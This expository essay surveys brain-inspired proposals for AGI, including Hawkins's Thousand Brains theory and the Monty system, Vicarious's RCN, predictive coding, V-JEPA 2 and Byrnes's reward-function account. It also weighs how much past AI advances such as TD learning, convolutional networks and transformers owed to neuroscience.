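The column stores these locations in a reference frame, a set of coordinates fixed to the mug instead of to the hand or the room. Hawkins got the idea partly from grid cells, neurons near the hippocampus that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal walks around. He suggests that every column has similar cells, which track positions on objects and even in abstract subjects such as mathematics. Brain scans have shown grid-like patterns in parts of the cortex when people navigate or think about objects that vary along two dimensions, but scans average over too many neurons to show whether every column has its own reference frames.

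The theory still needs a way for columns to combine what they have learned. The Thousand Brains Project's *FAQ* gives the example of a car, whose wheels, doors and seats are also objects. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (2025) proposes that long-range connections between areas let columns build models of such compound objects, even though those connections don't form a simple hierarchy.

### How Monty recognises a mug

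The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Numenta, has built a program on these ideas and named it Monty after Mountcastle. In its first published tests, Monty explored simulated objects through a camera that captured only a small patch at a time. For each patch, Monty recorded a location, the direction and curvature of the surface, and details such as colour. It stored these records as points in coordinates fixed to the object.

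When Monty meets an unidentified object, it keeps a score for thousands of hypotheses. Each one specifies an object, an orientation and a location, such as the rim of a mug that is lying on its side. After every movement, Monty updates the location under each hypothesis:

*x*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁ + *R*⁻¹*v*ₜ,

where *v*ₜ is the movement through the room and *R* is the rotation that the hypothesis assigns to the object. If the mug is on its side, a movement to the right may be a movement towards its base. Monty then compares the new patch with what it stored near that location, and raises or lowers the score. A mismatch in colour can't lower a score but a mismatch in shape can, so the program relies mostly on shape. When one hypothesis is far enough ahead of the others, Monty stops.

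Monty can also plan where to look next. If its two leading candidates are a mug and a soup can, it lines up its models of them, finds the point where they differ most, and moves to where the handle should be.

Several modules can work together through what Hawkins calls voting. Suppose one module's leading hypothesis is that its sensor is on the mug's rim. It uses the distance and direction between its sensor and a second module's to calculate where on the mug the second sensor must be. If the second module already has a hypothesis close to that location, that hypothesis's score rises. Two modules that have both detected mug-like features therefore reinforce each other only if their hypotheses also agree on where the mug is. Adding modules greatly reduced the number of movements Monty needed, with about the same accuracy.

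Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, trained Monty on 77 household objects, showing it each one in 14 orientations, and then tested it under increasingly difficult conditions:

| Test condition | Objects recognised |
|---|---|
| Familiar orientations | 98.6% |
| Familiar orientations, with noise in the sensors | 95.1% |
| New orientations | 93.0% |
| New orientations, with noise | 88.1% |
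| New orientations, with noise, and every surface the same blue | 73.1% |

After a single view of each object, Monty recognised about half of them in new orientations, compared with 1.3% for guessing. An image-recognition transformer that started from random parameters recognised about 30%. A transformer pretrained on 14 million images named the objects about as well as Monty but was worse at working out their orientation. When the researchers taught the objects one at a time, the pretrained transformer forgot earlier objects as it learned new ones, while Monty's accuracy fell only slightly.

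This is the kind of lasting, quick learning that LLMs lack, but Monty achieves it in an unusually easy setting. It learns each object by adding points to a separate record, so new objects have little to overwrite. Leadholm and colleagues reply that Monty ends up with only about 4 million stored numbers, compared with the transformer's 86 million parameters. That answers the objection that Monty simply uses more memory, but its separate records still make overwriting easier to avoid. Monty hasn't yet had to learn skills that draw on shared knowledge, as chemistry and cookery do.

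Monty also began with a great deal of help from its designers, who programmed in the geometry of three-dimensional space, gave it a camera that measures depth, and told it the identity and orientation of every object during training. The objects didn't move, and Monty didn't have to use them for anything. Monty is good evidence that movement and reference frames help a system recognise shapes from little experience, but it gives almost no evidence for Hawkins's larger claim that people think about mathematics or politics in the same way.

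In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins treated continual learning, learning through movement, many separate models and reference frames as requirements for an intelligent machine. Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) are more modest in *The Thousand Brains Project*, where they describe their work as an "alternative, complementary form of AI".

### Built-in assumptions about shapes

Monty learns from few examples because its designers built in suitable assumptions. So does the Recursive Cortical Network (RCN), a vision model that George and colleagues at the startup Vicarious based on features of the visual cortex.

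The visual cortex, for example, has some groups of cells that respond mainly to outlines and others mainly to surfaces. People can recognise a banana in rainbow colours or a chair made of ice the first time they see one, which suggests they represent shape separately from appearance. RCN therefore has one model for outlines and another for surfaces. Outlines in the world usually continue smoothly, and the cortex has sideways connections between cells that respond to edges at similar angles. RCN has similar connections, which keep the pieces of an outline together when RCN stretches or bends a shape to fit an image.

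Signals in the cortex also travel back from later areas to earlier ones, and RCN uses such feedback to resolve ambiguities. For example, a few strokes of squashed handwriting may look like an "m" on their own, while the whole word makes more sense if they are a "u" followed by an "n". RCN passes messages up and down its layers until it finds an explanation that fits the whole image reasonably well, even if part of that explanation looked less likely at first.

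Vicarious tested RCN on CAPTCHAs, the distorted strings of letters that websites used to keep out automated programs. People can read a new style of CAPTCHA without practice, so CAPTCHAs were a fair test of generalisation. In *Science* in 2017, George's team reported that RCN solved 66.6% of the strings from Google's reCAPTCHA and 57% to 64% of those from three other systems. Security researchers considered a CAPTCHA system broken if a program could solve 1% of its strings.

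A conventional neural network scored higher than RCN on reCAPTCHA, at 89.9%, but it had trained on millions of labelled strings, while RCN had learned mostly from clean examples of single letters. When the team increased the space between letters by 15%, the conventional network's score dropped to 38.4%, and at 25% it dropped to 7%. RCN's score improved as the letters moved apart, as a person's would. This is strong evidence that the right assumptions can replace a great deal of training data on a narrow task.

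RCN did not become the basis of a general vision system. Vicarious turned to software for industrial robots, and Alphabet bought the company in 2022. George and some colleagues moved to DeepMind. In 2020, George and colleagues had expected unified models like RCN to outperform others in the long run because they need less data and generalise better. So far, large trained networks with much weaker built-in assumptions have been more successful. The reason may be that people have to design assumptions like RCN's one at a time, and an assumption that helps with vision, such as that outlines are smooth, doesn't help with other tasks, such as understanding a contract.

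Experiments with newborn chicks and vision transformers give another reason to doubt that vision needs such detailed assumptions. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University raised chicks in chambers where the only object they saw was a virtual one on a screen. The chicks could recognise it from new angles. In 2023 Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood trained vision transformers on simulated views from inside the same kind of chamber, and the transformers could do the same recognition tasks. The researchers built little more into the training than the assumption that images seen close together in time probably show the same thing.

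### Inference in any direction

Marblestone told Patel his guess that any area of the cortex may be able to predict any part of its input from any other part, rather than specialising in one kind of prediction. He calls this omnidirectional inference. For example, an area could predict lip movements from the sound of a voice, or the voice from the lip movements. It might also predict the body's own reactions, such as a laugh or a faster heartbeat.

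An LLM, in contrast, natively predicts only what comes next. Multiplying its probabilities for successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text. In principle, this is enough to answer questions in every direction. Let *a* be the text before a gap, *b* the text after it and *m* the missing words. Then

P(*m* | *a*, *b*) = P(*m* | *a*) P(*b* | *a*, *m*) / Σ P(*m*′ | *a*) P(*b* | *a*, *m*′),

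where the sum runs over every possible way *m*′ of filling the gap. For a model with 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary, a gap of two tokens has 10¹⁰ possible fillings, and a gap of ten has 10⁵⁰. So the model's predictions contain the answer, but nobody can afford to extract it this way.

The direction of training affects what models can recall. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity child of a given parent only 33% of the time. The model could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the weakness is in what it stores in its parameters. People have a milder version of the problem. Most know the alphabet perfectly but struggle to recite it backwards.

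Patel asked why developers couldn't just train models to predict every part of their data from every other part, and Marblestone replied that this might be the answer. Researchers have already moved in this direction. BERT, a language model Google introduced in 2018, learned by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. LLaDA, which a group led by Renmin University of China released in 2025, trains with anything from almost none to all of the text hidden, so it learns to fill gaps wherever they occur. When given a line of a poem, it did better than GPT-4o at supplying the line before it.

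Marblestone also considers a more demanding possibility, that the brain might work out the answer to an unfamiliar question when it comes up, by trying possible explanations and keeping those that fit. A trained network, by contrast, can quickly answer the kinds of question it has practised because training has built the answers into its parameters, which researchers call amortised inference. People recognise a face in a fraction of a second, which leaves little time for trial and error, so Marblestone thinks the brain must use some shortcuts of its own. Patel noted that LLMs now do something like this trial and error when they reason at length, proposing an approach, rejecting it and trying another.

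The evidence that brains perform omnidirectional inference is only suggestive. Most connections from one cortical area to another have a counterpart running the other way, and the senses influence each other. For example, people who hear "ba" while watching lips form "ga" often report hearing "da". But these facts also fit less general kinds of feedback. Marblestone said that nobody knows what the cortex trains itself to predict.

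### Predictive coding

Predictive coding is a more specific theory of how the cortex might make such inferences. It says that later areas continually predict the activity of earlier ones, and earlier areas send back only the errors. In the simplest version, a later area with activity *r* predicts the signal *x* through a table of connection strengths *W*, which leaves an error

*e* = *x* − *Wr*.

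The later area adjusts *r* until the error is small, in effect finding an explanation for the sensory input. The connections then change more slowly, each in proportion to the error at one end multiplied by the activity at the other. A synapse would need only local information, whereas the usual way of calculating gradients in a deep network requires error signals to travel back through all its layers.

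Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard trained a network of this kind on photographs in 1999. Some of its error-signalling units behaved like puzzling neurons in the visual cortex that respond to a short line but stop responding when the line gets longer. The network could predict a long line, so there was no error to signal. Later experiments found neurons in mouse visual cortex that respond strongly when the view suddenly stops moving while the mouse is still running. Neuroscientists still dispute how much of the cortex works like this. George and colleagues add that subtracting the prediction from the input makes sense only in some settings, and their own model combines prediction and input in a more general way.

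The theory does provide a mechanism for omnidirectional inference. Researchers can fix the activity of any units in a predictive-coding network and let the rest settle, and in 2022 Tommaso Salvatori and colleagues used this to make one trained network do several tasks. But James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that, under certain conditions, predictive coding changes connections in nearly the same way as ordinary gradient descent. If the cortex uses predictive coding, its learning rule may therefore be a biological version of one that AI already has, rather than a missing principle.

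### Predicting a summary of the world

LeCun wants systems to predict an abstract summary because much raw detail is unpredictable. In a video of a tree on a windy day, nobody can predict how each leaf will move. A system that has to predict every pixel will use much of its computation on the leaves' movements, which a summary can omit.

He calls this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, and V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, is its best-known example. During training, the program hides large parts of a video. One network, the encoder *E*, turns the visible part *x* into a list of numbers, and a predictor *P* uses these to guess the numbers for the hidden part *y*. The loss is

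*L* = ‖*P*(*E*(*x*)) − *Ē*(*y*)‖,

the distance between the guess and the description that a second encoder *Ē* gives of the hidden part.

If both encoders produced the same numbers for every video, the loss would be zero but the system would have learned nothing. Meta's researchers discouraged this by making the parameters of *Ē* a slowly changing average of those in *E*, instead of training *Ē* directly. This prevents the two encoders from reaching that trivial solution together in a few steps.

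V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of internet video. Meta then trained a version that also accounted for a robot's actions, using less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the desired result, this version predicts a description of the outcome for each of many possible actions, then chooses the action whose description is closest to the goal. In two laboratories that were not in its training data, it used a robot arm to pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%.

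Sixty-two hours is very little practice, but V-JEPA 2's earlier training used about sixteen times as many hours of video as the roughly 60,000 hours a twelve-year-old has been awake. That gap is much smaller than the gap between children and LLMs in number of words, although V-JEPA 2 also understands far less than a twelve-year-old does. Its results show that predicting summaries is a useful way to learn about physical movement, but not yet that it leads to general intelligence or that LLMs can't achieve it.

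LeCun often mentions how quickly babies and animals learn, but building V-JEPA 2 didn't require a discovery about neurons. It uses transformers trained by gradient descent, and its basic idea came from machine learning.

### How fear gets attached to a word

None of these proposals explains why a brain learns about one thing and ignores another. Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who works on AI safety, divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part, which includes the cortex and much of the amygdala, starts with very little knowledge. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, produces innate reactions and the rewards that guide learning.

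This division raises an awkward question, which Patel had heard from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Genes can't specify the concepts that each brain learns for itself, so how can they make people care about those concepts? Marblestone joked that he would be ashamed if LeCun heard him explain LeCun's theory badly. People evolved to feel shame long before LeCun or podcasts existed, so genes can't specify this particular reason for feeling it.

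Spiders illustrate Byrnes's answer. The steering part has crude senses of its own, and a small, dark shape moving quickly towards the body may be enough to trigger an innate flinch, which also counts as a bad outcome. This reflex responds only to the moving shape, so a spider in a jar or the mention of one doesn't trigger it.

A group of neurons in the amygdala then learns to predict the flinch from whatever was active in the cortex shortly before it. In a simple version, each cortical feature *i* has an activity *xᵢ* and a weight *wᵢ*, and the weights determine a predicted probability *p* of flinching. After each moment, every weight changes by

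η(*y* − *p*)*xᵢ*,

where *y* is 1 if the flinch happened and 0 if it didn't, and η is again the step size. Suppose a child flinches at a spider in the kitchen. The weights for "spider" and "kitchen" both go up. The child then spends many uneventful hours in the kitchen, so that weight falls again, and "spider" keeps most of its own.

By then the child's cortex has learned that the sight of a spider, a picture of one and the word "spider" belong to the same concept, so any of them can activate it. When someone says "there's a spider on your back", the predictor responds, the steering part reacts to the prediction, and the child is frightened without having seen anything or ever having been taught to fear that sentence.

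The steering part can also use these predictions in its reward function, so the child learns to avoid sheds where spiders live. The genes need to specify only the reflex, the predictor's learning rule and a few connections, which would take up little of the genome. The same mechanism could attach shame to LeCun's opinion if the steering part starts out recognizing some crude signs of disapproval or high status.

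For evidence, Marblestone points to recent surveys of cell types in the mouse brain. Researchers classified cells by the genes they were using and found many more unusual types in steering regions than in the cortex. This would make sense if genes wire the steering regions in detail and leave the cortex to learn. Fruit flies also have a learning centre in which particular dopamine signals train particular groups of neurons to expect food or harm.

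The cell types are weaker evidence than they may seem. The hypothalamus and brainstem also control breathing, body temperature, hunger and hormones, which could account for much of the variety in their cell types. A list of cell types shows where genes specify a lot of detail, but not that the cortex learns anything from that detail. Marblestone accepts that nobody yet knows how these cells connect or what their circuits do.

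Engineers have not built a complete system on Byrnes's theory, but they have built systems that resemble parts of it. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI gave a game-playing program a built-in reward for reaching situations it could not yet predict, a simple form of curiosity. The program beat the average human score on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which ordinary rewards are too rare to learn from. Developers of LLMs also train one network to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its predictions to reward another network. The first network can score answers on subjects that no human rater has covered, for much the same reason that a fear of spiders extends to sentences about spiders.

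Marblestone told Patel that he had no very strong claim that LLMs can't reach AGI, and that he hadn't really worked on AI since LLMs took off. He is hesitant about them because they look so unlike what neuroscientists think brains do. Byrnes concedes in his writings that AI researchers might reinvent the brain's methods without copying them.

Byrnes's theory may matter more for making AI behave well than for making it capable. As Marblestone describes Byrnes's view, a machine could become very intelligent with only a few innate drives, such as curiosity, but would need many more to have anything like human kindness or conscience. LLMs have already learned language without the interest in faces and eye contact that helps babies learn it. If Byrnes is right, AGI doesn't require most of the reward functions that a human brain needs.

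### Which experiments would tell them apart?

The proposals overlap. Marblestone combines omnidirectional inference with Byrnes's reward functions, and Hawkins's columns could exist in a brain that has both. But each proposal makes a prediction that the others don't depend on.

| Proposal | Experiment | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns that model whole objects | Record from one column in the touch cortex while an animal explores a familiar object | Some neurons track the location on the object, however the object is turned | All the neurons track only the skin and the local texture |
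| Built-in assumptions about shapes | Show a partly hidden object to a newborn animal | It treats the object as whole | It needs weeks of experience first |
| Omnidirectional inference | Teach an animal that A comes before B, then present B alone | The cortex reactivates its response to A | The cortex predicts only what follows B |
| Innate reward functions | Block a young animal's flinch signal but leave its senses intact | It learns to recognise the danger but not to fear it | It learns to fear the danger anyway |

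The newborn test already has some results, and they differ between species. Chicks that have seen only one complete object treat it as the same object when a bar hides its middle. Newborn babies seem not to do this, but they start to over their first few months. So evolution can build this assumption into a brain, but human brains apparently acquire it through experience or later growth.

However, experiments on animals can't settle what AGI needs. Researchers would have to train networks that differ in only one feature on the same data, and measure how much that feature reduces the experience a network needs. If better reward functions cut the experience needed a thousandfold and reference frames barely reduced it, Marblestone's hunch would be right about AI, even if it turned out to be wrong about brains.

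All four proposals might also rely on the wrong concepts. Patel wondered whether neuroscientists have the right ones, and Marblestone mentioned György Buzsáki, who thinks they should stop looking in the brain for ideas from psychology and AI. Buzsáki wants them to start with the brain's own activity, such as its rhythms, and develop new concepts from that. If he is right, an important principle could be missing from the table because nobody has a word for it yet. Marblestone would fund both approaches, but expects the one that borrows from AI to work reasonably well.

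### Finding the same principle without a brain

Engineers have developed methods similar to most of these ideas in other ways. Monty identifies an object much as a robot works out where it is in a building, by tracking many possible positions and eliminating those that don't fit. Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge the similarity, and cite a robotics group that had used such a method to recognise objects in a robot's hand by 2014. Image compression researchers separated outlines from textures before RCN did. Language researchers got models to fill gaps in any position by changing what they hid during training.

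This suggests that clues to a general principle of learning can be found outside the brain, although the brain did help. Hawkins and George combined ideas that other engineers had not put together, and George says his team learned how to schedule RCN's messages from the timing of signals in the cortex.

The brain's particular reward functions are different because nothing in mathematics or physics implies that a small dark shape should cause a flinch, or that a raised eyebrow should hurt. These reactions evolved because of how our ancestors lived, so anyone who wants the full list will have to study brains or behaviour. Of the proposed features, these reward functions are also the ones a machine could most easily lack and still be intelligent.

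## How much has AI owed to discoveries about the brain so far?

Hawkins, George and Marblestone expect research on the brain to provide something AI still lacks. Their expectation would be more convincing if AI's earlier advances had come from discoveries about the brain. Some did, but engineers found others before neuroscientists recognised them in the brain. The methods that LLMs depend on most draw very little on neuroscience.

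### Neurons and vision

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a simplified nerve cell that adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. In modern notation, it outputs 1 when

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … ≥ θ

and 0 otherwise. Each *x* is an input, each *w* the strength of a connection, and θ the threshold. With two inputs of strength 1, a unit with a threshold of 2 fires only if both inputs are on, and a unit with a threshold of 1 fires if either is. Networks of such units, with some negative strengths, can compute any logical function. Rosenblatt's perceptron added a rule for learning the strengths from examples.

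The idea of the artificial neuron came from the brain, but it needed mathematics too. According to *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning*, McCulloch and Pitts drew on Turing's work on computation. The artificial neurons used in AI are also much simpler than real ones. In 2021, David Beniaguev and colleagues found that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a detailed model of a single cortical neuron.

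Convolutional networks owe more to specific findings about the brain. Starting in 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Cells they named simple responded best to a line at one angle in one place. Cells they named complex responded to a line at one angle anywhere within a small region. In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built a network that alternated layers modeled on these two kinds of cell, and in 1989 LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network to read handwritten digits.

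Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, pointed out that the networks don't match Hubel and Wiesel's recordings. The networks use the same detectors everywhere in a picture, whereas Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells varied in shape and responded to areas ranging from 4 to 10 degrees across.

Copying the same detector to every position made the networks practical, although it departed from what biologists had found in the visual cortex. A detector that looks at a patch of 5 by 5 pixels has 25 connection strengths and fits into a picture of 100 by 100 pixels in 9,216 positions. A network that learned a separate detector for each position would need 230,400 strengths instead of 25.

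Neuroscience still deserves some credit for convolutional networks, because Fukushima based their layered structure on Hubel and Wiesel's discovery. But that doesn't make the discovery necessary for machine vision. Since 2020, transformers with much less built-in knowledge of images have matched convolutional networks at image recognition, given enough training data.

### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

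A chess player who loses on move 40 may have made the decisive mistake on move 15. A learner that waits for the final result can't easily tell which move was the mistake. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, addresses this by comparing each prediction with the next one. If a player expects to win and then, after the opponent's reply, expects to lose, the player can learn from that change before the game ends.

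Let *r*(*t*) be the reward at time *t*. The learner tries to predict the total reward still to come,

*V*(*t*) = E[*r*(*t*) + γ*r*(*t* + 1) + γ²*r*(*t* + 2) + …],

where E means the average over what might happen, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Everything after the first term is just γ times the next prediction, so correct predictions satisfy *V*(*t*) = E[*r*(*t*) + γ*V*(*t* + 1)]. A learner's estimates, written V̂, usually don't, and the mismatch is the TD error:

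δ(*t*) = *r*(*t*) + γV̂(*t* + 1) − V̂(*t*).

When δ is positive, things have turned out better than expected, and the learner raises V̂(*t*). When it is negative, the learner lowers it.

Suppose that γ is 1, and that a light always comes on shortly before a drop of juice worth 1. At first the learner predicts no juice, so the juice produces an error of 1. The learner then raises its prediction for the moment just before the juice. On the next trial the prediction jumps at that earlier moment, which produces an error there and raises the prediction for the moment before. After many trials the error has moved back to the light, and it goes no further because no earlier signal predicts the light.

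| | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, juice arrives | 0 | +1 |
| After training, juice arrives | +1 | 0 |
| After training, no juice | +1 | −1 |

The physiologist Wolfram Schultz had meanwhile been recording from dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. These cells sit in the midbrain and release dopamine over large parts of the brain. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a light came on to get fruit juice. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reports that most of the neurons at first fired a short burst after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its normal rate exactly when the juice should have come. These three responses are the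 three rows of the table.

Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996), in *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning*, had already worked out how dopamine neurons could calculate such an error and use it to change synapses. Researchers have since found dopamine responses that the theory doesn't explain, and Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, call its original form "probably too simple". But it predicted both the direction and the timing of the neurons' responses, a success few theories of the brain have matched.

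Schultz and colleagues write that data on how animals learn originally inspired TD learning, while Starkweather and Uchida describe it as originating in computer science. Both descriptions are fair. Sutton and Barto studied animal experiments, including one in which a rat that already expects food after a light learns nothing about a sound that accompanies the light, apparently because the food no longer surprises it. However, Gershman notes that Sutton and Barto wrote about much the same experiments in 1981 and 1990, and only the later work used TD learning. They made the change because they understood the engineering problem better by then.

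This shows that the animal data were not enough to produce the algorithm, though they may have helped. Those data were about behaviour, and dopamine played no part in the algorithm's development. By the early 1990s, before anyone had published the match between TD learning and Schultz's dopamine recordings, Gerald Tesauro at IBM had written a program that used TD learning to play backgammon nearly as well as the best people. Neuroscientists learned from the recordings what dopamine might be for, and engineers gained some reassurance about a method that already worked.

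### Backpropagation, transformers and scaling

Gradient descent requires the effect of every parameter on the loss. Backpropagation calculates all these effects in one sweep from the output back to the input. In a tiny network, one connection multiplies an input *x* by *w*₁ to give *h*, and the next multiplies *h* by *w*₂ to give the output *y*. The chain rule of calculus then gives

∂*L*/∂*w*₁ = (∂*L*/∂*y*) · *w*₂ · *x*.

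The formula for *w*₁ contains *w*₂, so a synapse that learned this way would need information about the strength of another synapse further along. Neuroscientists have not found a way for that information to travel back. Francis Crick complained in 1989 that backpropagation was an unrealistic account of the brain. Predictive coding may let the brain approximate backpropagation in another way, but researchers did not get the idea for backpropagation from the brain.

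Engineers were using the mathematics behind backpropagation around 1960 to plan the flight paths of aircraft and rockets. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised it for neural networks in 1986. Rumelhart was a psychologist and all three wanted to understand minds, so they worked on networks because of their interest in the brain, but they did not get the method from the brain.

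The transformer owes even less to neuroscience, although the name of its main technique, "attention", comes from psychology. Machine translation researchers introduced attention in 2014 so that a network could use particular words of the original sentence as it translated. The transformer's designers then built a network around it, largely so that chips could process many words at once. Human listeners, by contrast, have to take in words in order and cannot recall the last 100,000 exactly.

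*Brain-AI convergence* claims that the cortex also uses a hierarchy of attention-based processing. If experiments confirm this, the transformer will be another case, like TD learning, in which engineers found a mechanism before neuroscientists found it in the brain. For now, the parallel is much looser than the one between TD learning and dopamine, because "attention" can describe many different mechanisms and the claim includes nothing as exact as the dip in dopamine neurons' firing when juice is late.

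The evidence for scaling up language models came from experiments on artificial neural networks. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, a physicist, and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss, a measure of prediction error, was proportional to *N*<sup>−0.076</sup>, where *N* is the number of parameters, when data and computing power were not limiting. A model with ten times the parameters had a loss about 16% lower. Companies spent heavily on larger models because of this regularity, which no measurement of a brain would have revealed.

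### The NeuroAI proposal

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has a doctorate in neuroscience. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he and his colleagues argue that the human brain is worth studying closely because it is the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible. They expect neuroscience to suggest new algorithms and to support existing ones when researchers find something similar in the brain.

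One of their examples concerns catastrophic forgetting. Some synapses become harder to change after an animal learns a skill. DeepMind researchers gave a network a similar tendency by adding a penalty to the loss on each new task:

*L* = *L*ₙ + (λ/2) Σ *F*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ\*)².

Here *w*ᵢ\* is the value of parameter *i* after the old task, *F*ᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets how strongly the network protects old skills. Parameters that the old task hardly uses can change freely, and the important ones stay close to their old values. The network learned several Atari games in turn and forgot much less than usual. The idea came from neuroscience, but it hasn't given LLMs lasting learning.

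Experience replay is a less convincing example. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program stored its experiences and trained on them repeatedly. Its developers compared this to the hippocampus replaying the day's activity. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had described the technique by 1992, two years before the best-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats.

A larger group has proposed a field called NeuroAI. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) wrote that neuroscience had long been an important driver of progress in AI, and they changed "important" to "essential" in the version published in 2023. The 27 authors include LeCun, Hawkins and Marblestone. They suggest an embodied Turing test, in which an artificial animal has to behave like the real one, so an artificial beaver would have to build a dam. In a podcast from the neuroscience magazine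 The Transmitter (2024), Zador also argued that development and evolution could suggest ways to learn from less data, that animals could show how to balance many objectives at once, and that spikes could save energy.

These are sensible places to look, since the gap in data efficiency is the best evidence that brains have something AI lacks. But Zador and colleagues call for research to "accelerate progress in AI", and research could do that without being necessary for AGI. Even if neuroscience had been essential to everything AI has achieved so far, AGI might not require another discovery from it.

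The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* reports a reply to the objection that aeroplanes don't flap their wings. The reply is that aeronautical engineers aren't trying to achieve "bird-level" flight, whereas AI researchers do want to match human intelligence, and that the Wright brothers also studied birds. This is right about the Wrights, but "human-level" refers to what a machine can do, not how it does it.

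Gershman doubts that anyone can discover principles by studying the brain alone. Researchers have to know what kind of structure to look for in their recordings, and they have usually learned that from other fields. Neuroscientists took information theory from communications engineering and models of memory from statistical physics. He concludes that ideas have mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience, and that "biology is not necessary for progress in AI".

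Gershman does think that evidence from brains can help researchers choose between algorithms, as findings about dopamine did for TD learning. Researchers may also have more to learn from brains about energy. When Harvard set up an institute for research on natural and artificial intelligence, Gershman suggested limiting its computers to the power of a light bulb, which is all a brain uses, but nobody took up the suggestion.

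His argument is strongest against the idea that AI succeeded by copying the brain. It is weaker as an account of the brain's influence on AI, because he asks whether the data determined an algorithm, which data almost never do in any field. Neuroscience can also influence AI without supplying a method. In *Inspired, but not mimicking*, the computer scientist Zhi-Hua Zhou says that neuroscience can suggest which problems to attempt, but that the solutions usually have to come from mathematics and engineering. For several decades, knowing that brains are networks gave a few researchers a reason to keep working on artificial networks when most of their colleagues had given up.

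Recent assessments by neuroscientists are similar. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra used citations to trace what each field takes from the other. Neuroscientists mostly take tools from AI, and AI researchers mostly take classical concepts from neuroscience. He writes that AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little" in how they work. Citations are an imperfect measure of influence, since researchers stop citing ideas once they reach textbooks and sometimes cite neuroscience that didn't shape their work.

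David Sussillo has worked in both AI and neuroscience, with almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta and a post at Stanford, and he co-wrote the NeuroAI proposal with 26 others. The Transmitter interviewed him in October 2026 for *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?*, about how the two fields have diverged and where they might still meet. According to the magazine's caption, AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and neuroscience may still make discoveries useful to AI in the long term.

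### Do trained networks come to work like brains?

Even if engineers didn't copy the brain, training might lead networks to the same solutions. Neuroscientists test this by showing the same pictures to a monkey and to a network. They record how strongly neurons respond in the inferior temporal cortex, an area that helps monkeys recognise objects, and how active each unit in the network is. Then they try to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of the units,

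r̂(*s*) = β₀ + Σ βⱼ*a*ⱼ(*s*),

where *a*ⱼ(*s*) is the activity of unit *j* for picture *s*. They choose the weights β using some of the pictures and test the predictions on the rest. The score is the share of the neuron's variation from picture to picture that the predictions explain. A neuron responds a little differently each time it sees the same picture, so researchers usually compare the score with the most that any model could explain.

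In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that the better a network was at recognising objects, the better it predicted these neurons' responses, although nobody had trained it on brain data. Good networks now explain about half of the variation in those responses, according to *Reverse Predictivity* (2025).

The method has a flaw. If 200 of a network's 1,000 units behave like a monkey's neurons and the other 800 do something quite different, the weighted sum can ignore those 800, and the network will get a high score.

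Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar therefore ran the test in both directions, in a study that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in March 2026. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the 1,320 pictures they used, which showed ten kinds of object, such as bears and chairs, against various backgrounds. Another 300 showed the same objects in other artistic styles, such as outlines and drawings. The networks predicted the monkeys' neurons fairly well, but the neurons were much worse at predicting the networks' units.

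The networks seem to recognise objects partly by means that monkeys don't use. The recordings cover only a small part of the cortex, so a unit they failed to predict might still resemble an unrecorded neuron. But the same limitation applies when one monkey's neurons are used to predict another's, and Muzellec and Kar found no such asymmetry between monkeys.

The features that networks share with the brain appear to matter most for behaviour. In *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), the network units whose activity was best predicted from neurons were better than the worst-predicted units at predicting which objects people and monkeys could tell apart. This is a stronger reason to build more brain-like networks for studying human vision than for engineering, because a network can recognise objects accurately without making the mistakes a person would.

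Other recent results are mixed. MIT's *How visual learning happens in the brain* describes a July 2026 study in which animals and a network learned to identify the same objects, and the network reorganised itself in much the same way as the animals' brains. But its designers had given it a brain-like architecture, so the similarity did not arise entirely on its own. In *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position*, Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026) found that the monkeys' cortex represents an object's position in coordinates that fit perception, and that current vision networks do not.

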